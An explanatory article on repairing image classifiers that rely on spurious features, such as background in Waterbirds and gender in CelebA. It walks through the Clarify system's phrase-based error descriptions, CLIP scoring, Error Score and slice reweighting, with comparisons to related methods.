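# Correcting image classifiers with human-written descriptions of their errors

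## Why would a classifier need a written description of its errors?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, then measure how often it classifies new ones correctly. A classifier that scores well can still fail repeatedly on one kind of picture, because it relies on something that usually accompanies the class without defining it. One way to repair it is for a person to look through the errors and write a short phrase, called a failure description, that says what the pictures have in common. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a system built at Stanford University that uses these descriptions. A person types a phrase, software scores the training images against it, and the system uses the scores to give some images more weight in a second round of training.

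A description of two or three words can help even when developers already have thousands of labelled pictures, because the labels do not specify which features of a picture the classifier should use. A widely used dataset of birds illustrates this.

### A bird classifier that relies on water

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset to study this kind of failure. The classifier has to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. They cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a water background (an ocean or lake) or a land background (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and the rest of each class on the opposite background.

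The background here is a shortcut, or spurious feature. It predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class, since a gull in a forest is still a gull. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) described many of deep learning's problems as shortcut learning. Combining each class with each background gives four groups, and a group label marks which group an individual image belongs to.

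Research on shortcuts also relies heavily on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The task is to say whether a person's hair is blond, and the shortcut is gender. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of every group in both datasets.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
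| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

In CelebA, the shortcut mostly helps a classifier rule out "blond". About 98% of the men are not blond, so a male face is strong evidence against that label. A female face is much less informative, because roughly a quarter of the women are blond.

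Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over all N training images as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The loss ℓ grows as the model's output for image $x_i$ gets further from the label $y_i$. Every image has the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the terms in the sum. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, and its 95% accuracy would look good even though it would be wrong about every waterbird on land.

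Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the standard way and measured 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds test images. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, was 60.0%. On CelebA the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. When they stopped training after a single pass through the Waterbirds images, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background alone would give. The average stays high because it weights each group by its share of the training set, so misclassifying every waterbird on land lowers it by only 1.2 percentage points. The size of the gap depends on training settings. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, got 74.9% worst-group accuracy from standard training on Waterbirds.

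The same failure occurs in real photographs and scans, not only in artificial datasets such as Waterbirds. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markers predicted the diagnosis without showing anything about the lungs. They add that test images often contain the same correlation as the training images, so average accuracy overstates how well the classifier will do elsewhere. The problem persists in larger models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes some of these models' predictions of absent objects to backgrounds that usually accompany those objects, and *Escaping the SpuriVerse*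 (2025) introduces a dataset of errors caused by such correlations.

### What the training data cannot settle

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, in general, no algorithm can find the shortcut from the images and labels alone without some further assumption or information. Their example uses pictures of the handwritten digits 0 and 1 in red or green, with the digit's shape and colour as the only two features. The label agrees with both features in 63.75% of the pictures, with shape alone in 11.25%, with colour alone in 21.25%, and with neither in 3.75%.

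Two different processes could produce exactly these percentages. In the first, shape determines the label with 25% noise, and colour depends on the label, matching it 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. Colour therefore matches the label 85% of the time overall, and both features match it in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases. In the second, colour determines the label with 15% noise, and shape depends on the label, matching it 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Both features again match the label in 0.85 × 0.75 = 63.75% of cases, and the other three percentages are also the same. Colour is the shortcut in the first process and shape is in the second, but we can't tell from the pooled pictures and labels which process produced them.

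CMNIST, a dataset researchers in this field already used, follows the first history. Lin and colleagues built a counterpart that follows the second and tried several methods on both. EIIL, an algorithm that infers hidden subsets of the data, reached 67.2% test accuracy on CMNIST, where shape was the right feature, and 17.8% on the counterpart, where colour was. Standard training showed the opposite pattern, with 14.5% and 80.1%. A method that was also given which half each picture came from reached 66.4% and 84.7%.

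Waterbirds is slightly easier than this, since the bird fits every training label and the background fits only 95% of them. In principle, that difference could lead a network to rely on the bird, but in practice the network can fit the other 5% by memorising individual pictures. The standard model that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified all its training images correctly but misclassified two in five test images from its worst group.

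Some methods replace the missing information with an assumption. Just Train Twice, for example, assumes that the images a first model gets wrong probably belong to a small group, and gives them extra weight. Kirichenko and colleagues list it at 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a large improvement. But the assumption holds only if the first model relied on the shortcut, and the method still needs group labels on validation images (held-out images for checking and adjusting a model) to choose its settings.

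### A group label for every image

The older remedy supplies the missing information image by image. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is training that minimises the loss of the worst-off subset instead of the average loss. In Group DRO, the version that Sagawa and colleagues studied, the subsets are the groups:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

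Here $\hat{P}_g$ stands for the training images in group g, and the expectation is their average loss. During training, the algorithm shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss, so a high loss on the 56 waterbirds on land is no longer hidden by averaging over all the images.

Group DRO does not help if the network memorises its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. On CelebA, Group DRO with ordinary settings scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as standard training. Sagawa and colleagues had to add strong regularisation, which prevents a perfect fit. With tuned settings, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for standard training after similar tuning. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

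Kirichenko and colleagues found a way to use fewer group labels. They observed that a network with standard training usually learns to recognise both the birds and the background. When they replaced the scenery in the test images with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. The errors come mostly from the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a class and gives too much weight to the background. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the rest of the network and fits a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. It reached worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, using group labels only for the validation images.

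Even a small balanced set takes some searching, though. CelebA's validation images include 182 blond men among 3,056 blond faces, and someone has to pick them out. Group DRO needs a group label on every training image, which means 4,795 labels for Waterbirds, 162,770 for CelebA, and about 1.28 million for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. If there is a second shortcut, someone has to go through the images again.

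Annotators also have to know what to label, and Lin and colleagues point out that developers may not know beforehand which shortcuts their data contain. Delzer and Bender tested correction methods on small, badly skewed datasets and concluded that manual group annotation is often infeasible. The automated tool they tried instead performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

Part of this argument has since weakened. *SpurCon* (2026) uses ten hand-labelled images per group to estimate the shortcut's value for all the others. The estimates reached an AUC (50% is guessing, 100% is perfect separation) of 95.4% on Waterbirds and 80.9% on ISIC 2020, a set of skin-lesion images. The amount of hand-labelling therefore no longer has to grow with the dataset, but someone must still know that the background is the thing to label before labelling those ten images per group.

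Group labels don't have to be exact either. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender attribute from Group DRO and instead supplied "wearing lipstick" and four distractors, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the true attribute and 37.8% for standard training. Sorting the images roughly can evidently provide much of this improvement, which is encouraging for methods that sort images by a typed phrase.

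### Scoring images against a phrase

A phrase can help retrain a classifier only if software can find the images it applies to. OpenAI's CLIP model makes this possible. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Both produce vectors (lists of numbers) in the same space, so a phrase can be compared with an image. In each batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, training raised the similarity between images and their own texts and lowered the similarity between images and the other texts.

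The similarity in question is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For an image I with vector $e_I$ and a phrase T with vector $e_T$,

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,T)=\frac{e_I\cdot e_T}{\lVert e_I\rVert\,\lVert e_T\rVert}$$

Suppose that vectors had only three numbers, and that the phrase "water background" had the vector (1, 2, 2), a picture of a duck on a lake had (2, 2, 1), and a picture of a duck in a forest had (2, −1, 2). All three vectors have length 3, so the lake picture's similarity to the phrase is (2 + 4 + 2) / 9 ≈ 0.89 and the forest picture's is (2 − 2 + 4) / 9 ≈ 0.44. With a similarity threshold of 0.6, only the lake picture would match the phrase. These numbers are invented and CLIP's real vectors are far longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

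Nobody had to label either picture for its background. Once CLIP has computed the image vectors, trying a new phrase takes one more text vector and one short calculation per image. The scores are only as good as CLIP, however, and Lee and colleagues caution that it has limited coverage of specialised fields such as medical imaging.

### One phrase about a concept

In the digit example, the only missing information was whether to classify by shape or colour. The bird classifier also lacks just one fact, that the background should not count, and conveying it through 4,795 group labels is laborious. *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, an early abstract of the Clarify work, hypothesised that far less supervision is enough if it targets the mistakes of a model that developers have already trained. Lee and colleagues describe such feedback as concept-level. The phrase "water background"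 applies to the whole dataset, whereas a group label concerns one image.

Before Clarify, Murty, Manning and colleagues had proposed correcting models that process text with written statements, in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*. Their corrections, such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative", give the model a rule to apply. Clarify instead collects what Lee and colleagues call "negative knowledge", which tells a model what not to use. This requires less of the annotator, who only has to notice that the misclassified birds share a background and need not explain how to recognise a waterbird, which few people could do completely.

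Lee and colleagues argue that people are often better at identifying errors than at articulating complex rules, since much of what they know about recognising things is tacit. This is plausible, but they support it by citing Michael Polanyi's work on tacit knowledge rather than with an experiment that compares the two kinds of feedback. People can describe only the errors a model has already made, so they have to write the descriptions after a first round of training. The classifier still has to learn about birds from the original class labels, because a description of an error only marks one of the patterns in those labels as unreliable.

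## How does an annotator arrive at a phrase?

In Clarify, a web page shows the annotator how the trained classifier did on the validation images. Lee and colleagues explain the page with a toy classifier that should sort simple shapes into squares and ovals but has learned to sort them by colour.

### Two sets of squares

The page shows one class at a time. If the class is "square", every picture on the page is a square, with the ones the classifier got right on the left and the ones it misclassified as ovals on the right. The user only has to spot a difference between the two sets and doesn't need to know how the classifier works. Here, the squares on the left are blue and those on the right are red.

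The user then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it", here with the word "red". Lee and colleagues chose this wording because people may not know what a feature or a model failure is. The wording steers users towards things present in a picture, but a failure can also come from something missing, though several participants in the user study still typed "no water".

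Next, the software uses CLIP to compare the phrase with each validation image. It puts the images above a similarity threshold on the right and the others on the left, and gives the phrase an Error Score between 0 and 1. The matching uses a large version of CLIP called ViT-L/14, even when the classifier being corrected uses the smaller ResNet-50. In Lee and colleagues' published code, users download the image features before they start the server, so testing each new phrase is quick.

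Most people need more than one guess. The page keeps a table of earlier phrases and their scores. One participant struggled to remember the exact wording of each guess and asked for the latest entry to be highlighted.

### How the Error Score works

The Error Score measures how well a phrase separates the classifier's errors from its correct predictions within one class. For a threshold τ, let a(τ) be the share of misclassified images whose similarity to the phrase is above τ, and b(τ) the share of correctly classified images above it. Suppose we predict an error for every image above the threshold. The balanced accuracy of that prediction gives errors and correct images equal weight, however many there are of each:

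$$\mathrm{Acc}_\tau=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(\tau)+1-b(\tau)\big]$$

The Error Score takes the best threshold and rescales the result, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 1:

$$\text{Error Score}=2\Big(\max_\tau \mathrm{Acc}_\tau-0.5\Big)=\max_\tau\big[a(\tau)-b(\tau)\big]$$

The second form is easier to read. It is the share of errors the phrase matches minus the share of correctly classified images it matches. The table shows the calculation for an invented phrase at three thresholds.

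| Threshold | Errors matched | Correct images matched | Balanced accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 95% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.23 | 80% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.26 | 40% | 2% | 0.69 | 0.38 |

If no other threshold does better, the phrase's Error Score is 0.70.

Balancing matters because most classes have far more correct predictions than errors. In a class with 900 correctly classified images and 100 errors, using a phrase that matched nothing would mean labelling every prediction "correct", which would be right for 90% of the images, but the phrase's Error Score would be 0. Balancing also makes a high score easy to misread, because the classifier can still be right on most of the images that match the phrase. In the same class, the phrase from the table would match 80 errors and 90 correctly classified images. It is still informative, because the error rate is 47% among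 matching images and about 2% among the rest.

A phrase scores close to 0 if it describes the images the classifier gets right instead of the ones it gets wrong. For the squares, "blue" would score very low, even though it refers to the same shortcut as "red".

Lee and colleagues call the score a rough proxy and stress that training does not use it. The score still affects training, because they keep only the highest-scoring phrase for each class. If a user finds two separate problems among the squares, training can therefore use a phrase for only one of them.

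### A class, a phrase and a threshold

The user can set the threshold by hand after looking at a sample of images and their similarities. Otherwise the software picks the threshold that gives the highest Error Score. In the table, that threshold is 0.23. The session produces a triple (c, T, τ) of class, phrase and threshold, such as ("square", "red", 0.23).

All three parts are necessary. The class matters because the same feature can cause errors in one class and prevent them in another. For example, a water background makes the classifier worse at recognizing landbirds but better at recognizing waterbirds. Each phrase needs its own threshold because some phrases get higher similarities than others across all images. Together, the three parts form a simple rule for predicting which images of a class the classifier will get wrong. The software later applies this rule to the training images,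 which the user has not seen, to form the slices for retraining.

### Wrong guesses and bad matches

Suppose the user types "red" and the score is only 0.1. Either the guess is wrong and colour has little to do with the errors, or the guess is right but CLIP is bad at finding red squares from the word "red".

The score is low in both cases, so the user must look at the pictures. If those on the right are red, CLIP has matched the word correctly, and the user should go back to the first view and consider another attribute, such as size or orientation. If red and blue squares are mixed together on both sides, it makes sense to keep the idea and change the wording, perhaps to "crimson" or "red square".

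Rewording won't always work. A radiologist might correctly notice that a classifier relies on a hospital's marker in chest X-rays but never find a phrase that CLIP matches to the marker. The workflow Lee and colleagues describe has no step for picking out the images that contain it by hand.

A phrase can also score well without describing the cause of the errors. If most of the red squares were also small, "red" would score well even if size caused the errors. Clarify's users see only which features occur together with errors. They can't test a feature directly, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with their grey backgrounds. They also can't see whether a phrase helps. Lee and colleagues retrained the classifiers after the participants had finished, so the participants couldn't compare two phrases by their effect on accuracy and revise the worse one.

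### Keyword suggestions for ImageNet

Participants in the user study worked only on the class with the highest error rate in each dataset. Looking through every class in ImageNet would take far longer. Lee and colleagues annotated ImageNet themselves, using extra software to narrow the search.

The researchers first dropped classes with accuracy below 20% or above 80%, because the comparison needs enough correctly and incorrectly classified images. BLIP, an image-captioning model, then wrote a caption for each remaining image, and KeyBERT, a keyword extractor, selected up to 50 candidate keywords per class from the captions. The software calculated an Error Score for every keyword, ranked the classes by their best-scoring keyword and kept the top 100. For each of these classes, the annotator started from ten suggested keywords.

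The scores make the suggestions look more reliable than they are, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. In a class with 40 correct images and 10 errors, a phrase unrelated to the errors would still score about 0.2 on average, since the software chooses the threshold that works best on those particular images. The best of 50 such phrases would typically score about 0.5. Real keywords overlap in meaning, which reduces the effect, but some classes will have made the top 100 by luck. An annotator can reject a keyword that makes no sense for the pictures. The accuracy filter can also hide real patterns, because it removes every class above 80% accuracy, even if its few errors all have the same cause.

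### Later tools with typed feedback

Several tools from 2025 and 2026 partly resemble Clarify, but they tend to separate typing a phrase from reweighting. The closest match for the typing is *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a tool for object detectors, which are models that draw boxes around things such as cars and people. An engineer types a scenario into a search bar to retrieve the detector's errors that fit it. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) and a second language model have already written an explanation of each error, and the search compares the typed scenario with these explanations. By default, errors with a similarity above 0.5 count as matches, and the engineer can change this cut-off with a slider.

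One expert using VISLIX suspected that snow was a problem, typed "Car in the snow weather" and adjusted the slider until the slice contained five false detections and eight missed cars. The tool reported a precision of 0.38 (the share of detections that were real cars) and a recall of 0.27 (the share of real cars that the detector found). Those figures imply only three correct detections, which is very little evidence about snow. Clarify applies a phrase to correct and incorrect images alike, but in VISLIX only errors have explanations, so the software adds correct detections whose image vectors are close to those of the errors. The apparent harm from snow therefore depends partly on which correct detections it adds. Still, reporting precision and recall separately lets the engineer distinguish false detections from missed cars, which a single Error Score does not.

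*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an interactive tool from Apple and demonstrates it on Waterbirds. The tool has an image gallery next to a chat box, where the user works with a language model to develop hypotheses about the classifier's failures. The user then selects the promising ones to test. For each image, the tool prompts a vision-language model to judge whether the hypothesis fits, and converts the relative strength of "yes" and "no" into a match score between 0 and 1. It then plots accuracy against match score. If the hypothesis describes a real failure, accuracy should fall as the score rises.

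This avoids judging a phrase by a single cut-off. The accompanying test uses images with match scores above 0.5, measures how steeply the error rate rises within a sliding window, and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. But a window can contain as few as five images, so a short run of errors may be enough to pass, much as a lucky threshold can raise an Error Score. The tests also run in the background, in batches, which makes it harder to reword a phrase quickly than in Clarify. Zhang and colleagues evaluated an automated version without a user.

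Other tools have the annotator choose from a list instead of writing a phrase. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) works with classifiers that first score an image for understandable concepts and then predict the class from those scores. An expert reads through the concepts and marks the unwanted ones, such as "beach" or "grass" for birds. The paper's method, CBDebug, then uses the concept scores to label each image and calculates training weights from those labels. This is the method most similar to Clarify's retraining step. Recognising "beach" in a list is probably easier than thinking of it, and the result doesn't depend on the expert's wording. However, the expert can only mark concepts that the model already has, and a mark applies to the whole task, whereas a Clarify phrase applies to one class.

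In *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*, Chai, Qi and colleagues also had people type concepts, but for one image at a time. Crowd workers saw a picture with a heat map of the areas that influenced the classifier. They typed one concept that had misled it and one that it should have used. For an art studio classified as a museum, these were "leather bag" and "camera". Majority voting selected the ten leading concepts of each kind for every class, and an image generator used the valid ones to make new training pictures, such as an art studio containing a camera. Accuracy on 12 types of scene rose from 86.75% to 89.92% with 1,500 added images. The heat map gives workers a clue that Clarify's users lack, but a worker looking at one picture can't tell whether a leather bag explains many errors or just that one, which a page with two sets of pictures is designed to show.

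Some researchers ask experts what defines a class instead of what the errors have in common. In *HEPHA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), users drag and drop to edit logical rules, such as one stating that a conference room contains a table and no cabinet. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), the expert describes each class in words. A vision-language model uses the description to judge whether the regions that influenced the classifier are relevant, and retraining discourages the classifier from using irrelevant ones. The expert doesn't have to discover the shortcut, but does have to put into words how to recognise the class, which Lee and colleagues consider the harder task.

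*Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Google system for subjective categories such as "healthy food", does show users the effect of their feedback. The user labels borderline pictures and types a short reason wherever the classifier disagrees, for instance that a salad has too much cream. A language model proposes new definitions of the category, and the software keeps the one that best fits all the labels so far. That definition serves as the classifier's prompt, so the user sees the revised classifier's decisions on the next round of pictures. In 18 sessions of an hour and a half each, the resulting classifiers had F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) 7.5% higher than those from an automated method that broke the category down without the user. Rewriting a prompt takes no retraining, which makes it easy to show users the effect of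 their changes. Clarify retrains only the last layer of its classifier, so a preview might be practical there too.

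## How does a phrase become training weights?

After the annotator chooses a class, a phrase and a threshold, software sorts the training images of that class into two slices and retrains the classifier so that the larger slice can't dominate. The classifier never receives the phrase, so two phrases that sort the images identically have the same effect.

### From a phrase to two slices

Suppose the class is "waterbird" and the phrase is "forest". Lee and colleagues use the following procedure:

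1. CLIP scores every training image labelled "waterbird" against the phrase.
2. Images above the similarity threshold go into a matched slice and the rest into an unmatched slice.
3. The software retrains the classifier's last layer to make the larger of the two slices' average losses as small as possible.

In symbols, for class c, phrase T and threshold τ, the slices are

$$D_>=\{(x_i,y_i): y_i=c,\ \mathrm{sim}(x_i,T)>\tau\},\qquad D_<=\{(x_i,y_i): y_i=c,\ \mathrm{sim}(x_i,T)\le\tau\}$$

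and the training objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max\big(\mathcal{L}(f_\theta,D_>),\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta,D_<)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss over a slice. A classifier that relied on the background would have a low loss on waterbirds over water and a high loss on waterbirds in forests. The maximum would therefore be high, and the only way to lower it is to use something that works in both slices, such as the bird.

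Lee and colleagues train only the classifier's last layer and leave the rest, a CLIP image encoder, unchanged. The encoder therefore gives the last layer a fixed vector for each image, and the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector. Retraining only this layer takes little compute and adds no settings to tune beyond those of the original training.

The objective treats the two slices alike. A hand-set threshold for "water" could produce the same two slices as "forest", with their roles swapped. The automatic threshold would not produce that split, because "water" matches the waterbirds that the classifier gets right.

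### Fixed weights or the worse slice

Lee and colleagues tried two versions of the last step. The worst-slice version uses the objective above, and the slice-balanced version gives the slices equal total weight throughout training. Their results tables don't list the two separately.

Suppose "forest" matches 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land (80%) and wrongly matches 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water (5%). Both rates are assumed. The matched slice then has 98 images and the unmatched slice has 1,015. Slice balancing gives each image in slice D a weight of n / (2|D|), where n = 1,113 is the number of images in the class and |D| is the number in the slice. In standard training, every image has a weight of 1.

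| Training | Weight of a matched image | Weight of an unmatched image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 |
| Slice-balanced | 5.7 | 0.55 |
| Worst-slice, while the matched slice has the higher loss | 11.4 | 0 |
| Worst-slice, while the unmatched slice has the higher loss | 0 | 1.1 |

The worst-slice version repeats this choice for every minibatch, the small random set of images used for one training step. If the matched images in a minibatch have an average loss of 0.9 and the others 0.2, only the matched images affect that step. Once the matched images' loss falls below that of the others, the weight moves to the others. Over many steps, each slice gets enough weight to keep its loss close to the other's.

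Sagawa and colleagues avoided this kind of switching in Group DRO by shifting the weight gradually, because they had seen instability with an earlier algorithm that picked the worst group at every step. Noise could plausibly cause trouble in Clarify too, because a minibatch with 64 waterbirds would contain only about six matched images, and the average of six losses varies a lot. The noise probably matters less when training a single layer than when training a whole network.

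Sagawa and colleagues also compared fixed and adaptive weights, training whole networks with the true groups. Weighting each group by the inverse of its size gave worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, 3.4 and 5.6 points below Group DRO. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the fixed weights reached 64.8%, slightly below standard training, while Group DRO reached 77.7%. Weighting groups equally is evidently not always best, because some groups are easier to fit than others.

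For a last layer on frozen features, the difference is smaller in principle. Its usual loss is convex, so training has no separate valleys to get stuck in. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses and under mild conditions, the DRO solution is one of the best solutions for some fixed set of weights. The worst-slice version can be understood as a search for those weights. For whole networks, they gave a counterexample with two data points in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0.

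However, the adaptive worst-slice version would keep giving weight to a slice whose loss is high because its pictures are blurred or wrongly labelled, even though no shortcut is involved. Slice balancing limits such a slice to half of its class's weight.

### The classes without a description

The objective contains only images of the described class. Taken literally, a classifier could satisfy it by calling every picture a waterbird. The landbirds must therefore enter the loss too, but Lee and colleagues do not specify how, and their published code covers only the annotation page.

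How landbirds are included in the loss affects the balance between classes. If they counted as a third slice and all three slices had equal weight, waterbirds would make up two thirds of the total weight, compared with 23% of the training images. Adding the landbirds' ordinary average loss instead would give a different balance, and probably a different trade-off between the classes.

A phrase for one class may also leave much of the shortcut in place. In the Waterbirds training set, each background is 19 times as common among the birds it matches as among the others. If a phrase sorts the waterbirds perfectly by background, balancing puts half their weight on land and half on water. A land background is then only 1.9 times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds, which makes it weak evidence of a landbird. But a water background is still 10 times as common among waterbirds, because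 the landbirds' weights haven't changed. The classifier is therefore still likely to misclassify landbirds on water, and correcting that requires a second phrase, for landbirds.

In CelebA, by contrast, men make up 5.7% of the blond faces and 48% of the others. If a phrase such as "men" raised their share of the blond class to 50%, gender would barely help the classifier predict hair colour. One good phrase is therefore nearly enough to remove the shortcut in CelebA, but not in Waterbirds. The participants in Clarify's user study described only one class per dataset, so they had a better chance of removing the whole shortcut in CelebA.

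### When the phrase sorts some images wrongly

CLIP will not match a phrase perfectly, and a few errors can undo much of the balancing. Let p be the minority share of the class (here, the share of waterbirds that are on land), r the fraction of minority images that the phrase matches, and f the fraction of majority images that it matches by mistake. With slice balancing, the minority's share of the class's weight becomes

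$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

The left-hand fraction is the minority share of the matched slice, and the right-hand fraction is the minority share of the unmatched slice. In the "forest" example, 45 of the 98 matched images are on land (46%), as are 11 of the 1,015 unmatched images (1%). The two shares average 23.5%, which is much higher than the original 5% but less than half of the 50% that perfect sorting would give, even though the phrase matches 80% of the land images and only 5% of the others.

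The table shows the share for other values of r and f.

| Majority images matched by mistake (f) | r = 50% | r = 80% | r = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37.6% | 41.0% | 42.1% |
| 5% | 18.7% | 23.5% | 25.7% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 15.5% | 17.3% |
| 20% | 7.5% | 9.4% | 10.5% |

By this measure, false matches do far more harm than missed images. Raising r from 80% to 100% at f = 5% adds about two percentage points, whereas lowering f from 5% to 1% at r = 80% adds more than 17. This is because the majority group is much larger, so one per cent of the waterbirds on water is about 11 images, compared with about half an image for the waterbirds on land.

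The worst-slice version is less constrained because it can give the matched slice more than half the weight. But in the "forest" example, it can't raise the minority share above 46%, since that is the minority share within the matched slice.

The same arithmetic exposes a problem with the automatic threshold. The Error Score gives a percentage point of errors matched the same importance as a percentage point of correct images matched. Take the three thresholds from the earlier invented example, and suppose that the classifier's errors are exactly the waterbirds on land:

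| Threshold | r | f | Error Score | Minority share after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 95% | 45% | 0.50 | 5.3% |
| 0.23 | 80% | 10% | 0.70 | 15.5% |
| 0.26 | 40% | 2% | 0.38 | 27.3% |

The software would select a threshold of 0.23, but the threshold with the lowest Error Score gives the best balance. A threshold of 0.20 has a fairly good score but achieves almost nothing.

A high share can also be misleading. At 0.26, about 22 waterbirds on land would each have roughly 13 times their ordinary weight, while the other 34 would have about half their ordinary weight. Images that the phrase misses would then have less influence than in standard training. For example, this would happen if an annotator typed "bamboo", since some of the land backgrounds are broadleaf forest. The classifier might improve on waterbirds among bamboo and get worse on those among broadleaf trees. The table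 above does not show this harm from a low r.

Finding the minority images may matter more than the arithmetic suggests. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) blurred each Waterbirds training image and flagged it if a fully trained network changed its prediction. The idea is that the network memorises unusual images individually, so blurring is more likely to change its predictions for them. This flagged 69.6% of the waterbirds on land and 3.5% of those on water. Kumar then retrained the whole network with equal weight on the flagged and unflagged parts of each class. By the formula, this raises the share of waterbirds on land to about 26%. Test accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. About half the ideal share therefore gave roughly four fifths of the gain.

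Kumar concludes that catching minority images matters more than avoiding false matches. The results for landbirds cast some doubt on this. The method flagged a similar fraction of the landbirds on water (70.7%), but also 7.3% of the landbirds on land, about twice the rate of false matches among waterbirds. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% when using the true groups. That is about a quarter of the available gain, as one would expect if false matches were harmful. These figures come from a single training run on one dataset, so neither interpretation is well supported.

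*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) calculates a weight for each image instead of using only two weights, and the weights vary considerably within a group. They average 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 1.87 for those on water, which gives waterbirds on land about 22% of the class's weight, close to the "forest" example. Individual weights avoid the sharp boundary in Clarify's slices, which treat an image just above the threshold completely differently from one just below it.

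### What the theory predicts for noisy groups

The formula for the minority share closely matches a result about unreliable group labels. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, studied last-layer retraining when each image's shortcut label (such as "land" or "water") is wrong with some probability ε. This amounts to setting r = 1 − ε and f = ε. For a class with the proportions of the waterbirds, the minority share after balancing would be:

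| Wrong shortcut labels (ε) | Minority share after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% |

An error rate of 5% halves the share. At 50%, the labels are random, so balancing leaves the data unchanged.

Stromberg and colleagues proved that, in their model, worst-group accuracy also falls smoothly as ε rises from 0 to 50%, from the level that correct labels would give to the level of standard training. They also proved that giving the minority more weight and discarding majority images produce the same classifier when data are unlimited. The accuracy theorem assumes squared loss, two equally large classes, equally small minority groups, and features in which the class and the shortcut point in unrelated directions.

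In this model, a useless phrase doesn't help, but it does no harm. In Clarify it may do harm, because CLIP's errors are not random. If "forest" mostly matches waterbirds beside overgrown ponds, those pictures get the extra weight, and the classifier could learn a new error from them.

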